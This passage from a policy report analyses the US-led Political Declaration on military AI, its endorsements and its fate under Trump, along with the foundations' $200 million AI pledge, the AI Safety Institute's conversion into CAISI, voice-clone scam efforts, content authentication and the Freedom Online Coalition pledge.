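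The Lima wording is narrower than the February clause, which also covered actions critical to "informing" a launch decision and so would have applied to an AI warning system. Under the Lima wording, a president who personally orders a launch because of a false alarm from such a system has still kept control of the decision.

Non-nuclear states accepted such language elsewhere. In September 2024, 63 countries at a second military AI summit, in Seoul, adopted a blueprint that mentioned human control of nuclear weapons use, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*.

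In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia among the nine, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* points out that every other nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Voting against the resolution does not cancel the earlier pledges, but it suggests that nuclear powers prefer to make this promise in their own words rather than at the General Assembly's demand.

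### The measures applied to a targeting system

The Declaration applies to all military AI, so it already covers software that combines drone video with intercepted calls and gives a commander a ranked list of buildings to strike. Such software does not fit the usual description of an autonomous weapon, because the commander chooses the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat it as a weapon system in its own right.

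Measures A to C deal with institutions and law. The army has to adopt the Declaration's principles and take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews," to ensure that it uses the software lawfully. Steene and Jenks say that training in the law of armed conflict, or a procedure for reporting violations, could also count. The army should consider whether the software could help to protect civilians, perhaps by flagging hospitals near a proposed target. Senior officials must oversee the software's development and deployment. Steene and Jenks note that this measure does not extend to use, so a general might approve the software for service without ever seeing one of its lists.

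Measures D, E and G cover the people who work with the software. They must exercise appropriate care and take steps to minimise unintended bias, such as software that too often mistakes members of one ethnic group for fighters. The commander needs enough training to understand what the software does badly and to resist automation bias. This training requirement is probably the most important measure for a system that only recommends targets, because if the commander approves every building on the list without looking into any of them, the software is in practice choosing the targets.

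The remaining measures are technical. Under measure F, defence personnel must be able to understand and audit the data and methods behind the software. Measure H requires an explicit, well-defined use. Dean said the United States did not want armies to buy AI and then use it for something its designers never intended. If engineers built the software to find tanks in open desert, the army should not use it to look for militants in a city until it has defined and tested the new use. Measure I requires testing for as long as the software is in service, and if the software keeps learning, the army must check that its safety features still work. Measure J requires safeguards against failure. If the software began to recommend ambulances as targets, staff should be able to notice and respond, for example by switching it off.

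The Declaration's measures would make a careless army more careful, but six of the ten rely on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which each state interprets for itself. The Declaration sets no maximum error rate and no minimum time for considering a target.

The declaration also does not require a human to approve each strike. The introduction calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control", which a commander could satisfy by activating a system and accepting responsibility for what it does next. The army could connect its targeting software directly to a missile launcher and still comply with the ten measures, provided it had reviewed, tested and supervised the connected system. At Dean's briefing, a journalist said that US policy required a human to make the final decision whenever AI is involved in an attack. Dean confirmed this for nuclear weapons and did not address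 other weapons.

The Declaration gives nobody outside the defence establishment a right to check whether a state is following it. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that measure F does not require states to let outsiders audit anything. An endorsing state should release information about its progress, but it chooses what to release and when. The Declaration has no inspectors, and no complaints procedure that a family whose house was on the list by mistake could use.

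### Who has endorsed it

Harris said in her speech that 30 countries had joined the United States. The White House fact sheet that day named 31, which matches Steene and Jenks's total of 32 including the United States. On 13 November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) announced that the United States had joined 45 endorsing states, for a total of 46. The total reached 51 in January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*, and 54 by late March.

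By the most recent count, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration at the end of December 2024. China, Russia, India and Israel were not among them. The count comes from Palayer and Bruun (2025), *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Palayer and Bruun name Gaza and Ukraine as the conflicts where reported uses of AI have made military AI a pressing issue, so two of the armies that matter most here, Israel's and Russia's, are outside the Declaration.

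### New norm or existing practice

Depp wanted the Declaration to succeed but gave a strong argument for doubting its effect. He argued that a norm has to change what governments do, and that talking only to those who already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm".

Much of the text was familiar to American allies. Steene and Jenks trace measure D to one of the Pentagon's ethical principles and note that a NATO principle on bias is very similar. A NATO member that endorsed measure D was mostly restating a principle it had already agreed to.

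This is less true of the other endorsing states. More than half were European when Depp wrote, but they also included Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. A country that has not yet bought much military AI can adopt testing and training rules before it has systems and suppliers to defend. A voluntary standard is most likely to make a difference at that stage.

The United States also tried to put the Declaration into practice. According to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, by the co-host CISSM, 161 representatives of 60 countries attended the first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024, some of them online. Of these countries, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reported that they set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain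 led one on testing, defined uses and safeguards; Canada and Portugal led one on training and documentation; and Austria led one on legal review, senior oversight and bias. Pentagon staff demonstrated an online toolkit for applying such principles.

Austria's role is some evidence against the charge that the Declaration undermines a treaty. Austria has sponsored the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the month after the plenary it hosted a conference of 144 countries on regulating them. Its government evidently thought it could support both efforts. The November text also says that the Declaration does not prejudice discussions elsewhere.

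None of this proves that an army has changed its behaviour. Good evidence would be a case in which an endorsing state delayed, redesigned or cancelled a system because of one of the measures. The known results of the plenary were working groups and presentations, which might have led to such changes if the work had continued.

### The Declaration under Trump

American officials had planned annual plenaries, with the second in 2025, and were still promoting the Declaration at a UN side event in October 2024. But *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a survey of the diplomacy of 2025, records no second plenary.

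The US position at the United Nations changed too. In 2024 the United States voted for a resolution on military AI that invited states to continue talks and share good practices. In 2025 it opposed the follow-up, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States' *Explanation of vote* rejects any UN attempt "to assert control over AI" but welcomes engagement with other nations through channels outside the UN. The Declaration is that kind of engagement, but the American delegation did not mention it and instead cited the Pentagon's weapons policy and ethical principles.

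The third military AI summit, in A Coruña, Spain, ended on 5 February 2026 with a non-binding statement of 20 principles. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, whereas about 60 had backed each of the two earlier summit documents. The United States and China did not sign. The principles included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*. Most of these are close to what the United States had asked other countries to endorse in 2023, so the content alone does not explain its refusal. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported.

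China joined the call to action at the first summit in The Hague. An analyst cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes its later refusal in Spain partly to vague terms such as "responsible use" and partly to a concern that the rules would preserve the lead of countries that developed the technology first.

Four months later, on 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced Biden's. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It also keeps several of the Declaration's precautions as domestic policy: AI systems must be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested, personnel must be trained, and commanders remain accountable. Trump also ordered a policy within 90 days on governing AI in national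 security systems, which OMB's rules exclude.

The memorandum does not name the Declaration or international humanitarian law, though it requires compliance with applicable laws. Trump's concern is "ideological bias", while measure D addresses unintended bias. Trump also directed the State Department to work with allies on threats from foreign AI, rather than on agreeing standards of conduct.

Observers disagree about whether the memorandum makes military AI safer. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers it more careful than Trump's earlier approach, citing the testing requirements. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the promises about constitutional rights as "lip service". Both readings are plausible because a government can test its systems thoroughly and still use them in ways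 that civil liberties groups oppose.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that the military depends on. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. The Declaration never gave outsiders a way to check military AI, and Trump's policy reduces the influence that a supplier might have had.

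Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned against any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force, his office said. The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would make the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement for American forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Diplomats had removed that phrase from the Declaration in 2023.

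Washington does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement of the Declaration but no longer visibly promotes it. Several endorsing states, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany and South Korea, signed the A Coruña principles without the United States.

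## The foundations' $200 million, the AI Safety Institute and the smaller initiatives

Harris also announced that ten foundations had made an initial commitment of more than $200 million for AI work that matched her priorities. The US government did not control this money. The foundations were the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Democracy Fund, the Ford Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund.

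The foundations would work in five areas: protecting democracy and rights, using AI to innovate in the public interest, helping workers through the changes AI brings, making AI companies more transparent and accountable, and supporting international rules.

### What the foundations meant by the public interest

The White House loosely described AI in the public interest as AI that serves workers, consumers, communities and "historically marginalized people". In practice, the foundations mostly paid groups outside industry and government to study AI, expose its faults and argue for rules. *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* (Cino and Perkins, 2023) names three groups that Heising-Simons had funded that year, including the Distributed AI Research Institute, which does research independently of technology companies, and the Algorithmic Justice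 League, which campaigns against biased systems such as facial recognition.

Some of the money paid for building technology. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) gives the example of Common Voice, a project to make voice software work for a wider range of people. Mozilla was also developing open-source tools for auditing algorithms.

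Nearly all of this concerned harms AI was already causing. None of the five areas was about bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although some of that work could have fitted under accountability or international rules. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* mentions avoiding "both current and extreme harms", which is closer to the full spectrum of risks Harris described. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI, was not among the ten foundations.

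### How much of the money was new

Probably little of the foundations' $200 million was new money, though they described it in different ways. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says that the ten "have $200 million invested in this field", and MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* says they were "already investing" it. The joint release from the Ford Foundation describes them as "collectively contributing" the money, and the Kapor Foundation wrote of "collectively deploying" it. Only Mozilla clearly presented it as money to come.

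Press coverage was also unclear about whether the $200 million had already been invested. Beasley (2023) begins *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* by saying that the coalition "will invest at least $200 million", but later reports that the foundations had already invested that sum and had not said how much more they would spend.

The later statement fits the evidence better. The Ford release described its examples as "ongoing work" that built on years of investment, and gave no breakdown by foundation or year. Harris's description of the money as an initial commitment already made was strictly accurate, but many listeners would have understood it as a promise of $200 million in new grants.

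The ten foundations' $200 million looks large beside a 2024 estimate of AI grants. For *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (2024), David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, and Anamitra Deb, a director at Omidyar Network, searched a database of grants by American private foundations. They found more than $300 million for AI programmes of every kind, including medicine and climate, between 2018 and 2023. About a third went to governance and policy. They call the total a rough minimum because the database has gaps. If the $200 million was all past spending from those years, it would equal up to two-thirds of the total they found.

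The ten foundations may have counted generously. Ford told Beasley that it mostly gives its AI grantees several years of general operating support, which they can spend as they choose. This helps small organisations but makes "AI funding" hard to measure. If a civil rights group spends a tenth of its time on AI, a funder could count a tenth of the grant or all of it as AI funding.

Some members did announce more funding. Omidyar Network launched a $30 million AI fund in December 2023 and described it as part of the initiative. In May 2024 it joined Kapor Foundation and San Francisco Foundation in announcing a $25 million commitment (*National Funders Commit $25M*, 2024), but that was a response to an order by California's governor. In July, Ford dedicated more than $20 million to public interest technology, a field that includes much besides AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration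 Announces Commitments from Across Technology Ecosystem* (2024) lists the Ford money but doesn't mention the initiative Harris had announced eight months earlier.

### The complaint about political donors

The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation objected that Harris was promoting "left-wing megadonors". It pointed out that George Soros, who founded Open Society, gave more than $178 million to Democrats in the 2022 election cycle and nothing to Republicans. Pierre Omidyar, founder of Omidyar Network and Democracy Fund, had given $250,000 to a group opposing Trump.

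Those were the donors' personal contributions, and charitable foundations in the United States may not fund candidates. The complaint still has some merit. Harris was about to run for re-election as vice president, and she gave official backing to private funders who agreed to align their grants with her priorities. Some of their grantees would lobby her administration. The foundations also planned to fund work against disinformation, which many conservatives regarded as a pretext for suppressing their views. In a second article, the Daily Caller News Foundation cited a $130,000 grant from Democracy Fund for a portal that identified social media posts for removal during the 2020 election.

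The funders described their purpose differently. Laleh Ispahani of Open Society said that the failure to regulate social media had led to harms ranging from threats to children's safety to the erosion of democracy, and that AI could do worse. Her examples were deepfake videos, job losses and risk scores that needlessly keep people in prison. Workers and prisoners of any party could benefit from attention to these problems, though this would be easier to believe if the ten funders had included some Republicans.

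### The promised network and Humanity AI

The foundations said they would form a network to coordinate their grants and would meet people from other sectors "in the new year" to take stock of progress. There seems to be no public account of that meeting or progress report from the network. The Heising-Simons Foundation held a Technology and Society Summit in June 2024, according to its *CEO Fund*, but did not present it as the promised meeting. Foundations often meet in private, so the ten may well have talked without publicly reporting the results.

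In October 2025, MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a larger, five-year programme by ten foundations. Six were from Harris's group: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. The other four were the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. The announcement does not mention the 2023 initiative, so Humanity AI should not be called its official successor, though the two clearly overlap in members and aims.

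Democracy and labour remained priorities, while education, culture and security became areas of their own. International rules were no longer on the list. Humanity AI supports work based in the United States, whereas the 2023 group had meant to help people "across the globe".

Humanity AI also has an executive director, a small staff and a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, all of which the earlier group apparently lacked. Outsiders can follow the pooled money, but the rest is harder to follow because members also make their own grants and count them towards the $500 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reported that each member must fund at least one of the five areas. A foundation like Lumina, which already worked on education, could meet that condition without changing its grantmaking much.

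The first pooled grants came on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). Of the more than $18 million, $8 million went to named projects. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 each, including one to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Heising-Simons and Kapor had supported in 2023, and one to the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had pressed OMB for tighter waivers. Data & Society received $3 million to lead AI Civics, which will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI.

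Humanity AI (2026) accepted applications for the other $10 million from 10 September to 21 October. It wanted community-led projects in education, work or culture, and gave priority to those using AI models with openly available weights.

These sums are small compared with the industry's. Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* noted that the whole $500 million was a quarter of what one start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, had raised in its first funding round. But half a million dollars still pays for several researchers, and a policy group can find a flaw in a company's product without outspending the company.

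### The US AI Safety Institute

Harris said the new institute would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use", as MeriTalk reported. Of the measures in the package, it came closest to giving specific staff responsibility for AI safety under her broad definition. The White House asked it to evaluate dangerous capabilities, partly by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It was also to write technical guidance on watermarking, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy.

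Regulators could draw on that guidance, but the institute could not enforce it. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency that does not police companies. It therefore depended on cooperation, and at first it got a lot of it. About 200 companies and organisations joined a consortium to support its work in February 2024, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence*. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

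Even under Biden, the institute's work was narrower than its remit. Late in 2024 it and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered the models' skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not whether the models treated demographic groups differently. NIST did publish a report on labelling and detecting synthetic content in November 2024.

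Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, made the first name change in February 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. When the institute was launched in November 2023, the British government had said it would study social harms including bias and misinformation. Loss of control over AI remained within its scope, and in July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions.

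In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI still makes voluntary agreements with companies and tests their models, but it concentrates on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI, looks for hidden backdoors and argues against foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome. In February 2026, it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

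Both governments thus kept much of the catastrophic end of Harris's spectrum of AI risks and dropped discrimination. Neither institute now has anyone whose job is to study the kind of bias involved in the case of the wrongly imprisoned father she described. The word "demonstrable" is also awkward for people worried about loss of control, because the worst version of that risk concerns systems that do not exist yet.

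CAISI kept one kind of bias testing. In September 2025, it measured how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, along with how easily attackers could hijack the models. Both tests are reasonable, but a government that can measure political slant in chatbots could also test American models for racial disparities.

### The hackathon against AI-voiced scam calls

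The White House promised a virtual hackathon at which teams from technology companies would build AI to detect and block fraudulent calls, especially those using cloned voices. The software might examine data about the call as well as the voice, then warn the person who answered or end the call.

There is no public sign that the hackathon took place, but officials pursued the problem in other ways. On 31 January 2024 Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, led a meeting with regulators, telecoms companies and academics. Kathy Stokes of AARP, which represents older Americans, told them about a grandmother who lost $45,000 to a caller impersonating her grandson.

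Days earlier, thousands of New Hampshire residents had received calls that imitated Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) outlawed AI-generated voices in unwanted robocalls the next month. Fortune (2024) reported that New Hampshire's attorney general had by then traced the calls to a Texas company that the FCC had cited for illegal robocalls in 2003. A company willing to ignore the earlier rules may ignore a new one too, so people still need software that can recognise a fake.

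The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran a contest similar to what the White House had described. Its Voice Cloning Challenge had four winners, including Pindrop Security, whose system checks calls in two-second pieces and flags likely deepfakes. The FTC concluded that no single solution would be enough. The contest was the agency's own project, though, and winning did not guarantee that the software would reach older people's phones.

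### The call for content authentication standards

Harris also called on all nations to support international standards for identifying genuine government content and AI-generated or altered media. To show that a video is genuine, a ministry can attach a digital signature, a code that only it could have produced. A viewer's software can then check that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. To help identify AI-generated media, a developer can build a signal called a watermark into its model's output. This works only if the developer cooperates and nobody removes the watermark, so the lack of one does not prove that a video is real.

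The clearest diplomatic result came in March 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI that the United States had drafted. It encouraged internationally interoperable tools that authenticate content and trace its origin, including watermarks and labels. The resolution is not binding and does not specify a standard. Around the same time, Neuberger was still describing watermarking as under consideration, according to SC Media's *US bolstering deepfake crackdown*.

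That November the United States and its partners in a network of AI safety institutes announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. Harris's call does not appear to have led directly to any intergovernmental standard. The best-known technical standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry coalition that began work in 2021.

### The pledge on government use of AI

For the third small initiative, the State Department was to work with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 governments that promotes human rights on the internet, on a pledge modelled on the OMB draft. Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the finished text at a UN side event in September 2024, according to the coalition's *FOC Issues Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies*.

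The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024) contains seven measures. Five follow OMB's minimum practices: assessment, monitoring, training, public notice and remedy. The other two are that governments should respect international law and hold suppliers to the same practices.

The pledge is weaker than a memorandum that binds agencies. It lists what an assessment "may include", sets no deadline and leaves each country to apply the measures within its own legal system. Like OMB's rules, it excludes national security. It goes further than OMB's rules by asking governments to consider labour rights throughout a supplier's value chain, and it covers countries outside OMB's authority.

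The pledge also preserves some protections that Washington later removed at home. The coalition's members agreed that governments should notify people when AI leads to an adverse decision affecting their rights or safety, a duty that OMB dropped for US agencies in April 2025. Two months later, the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) cited the pledge. However, there is no good public evidence that a member government changed a particular AI system because of the pledge.

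The United States has since left the group. In January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), no longer served American interests. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) reported that Washington formally notified it on 10 February, and said it regretted the decision and remained open to working with the United States again.
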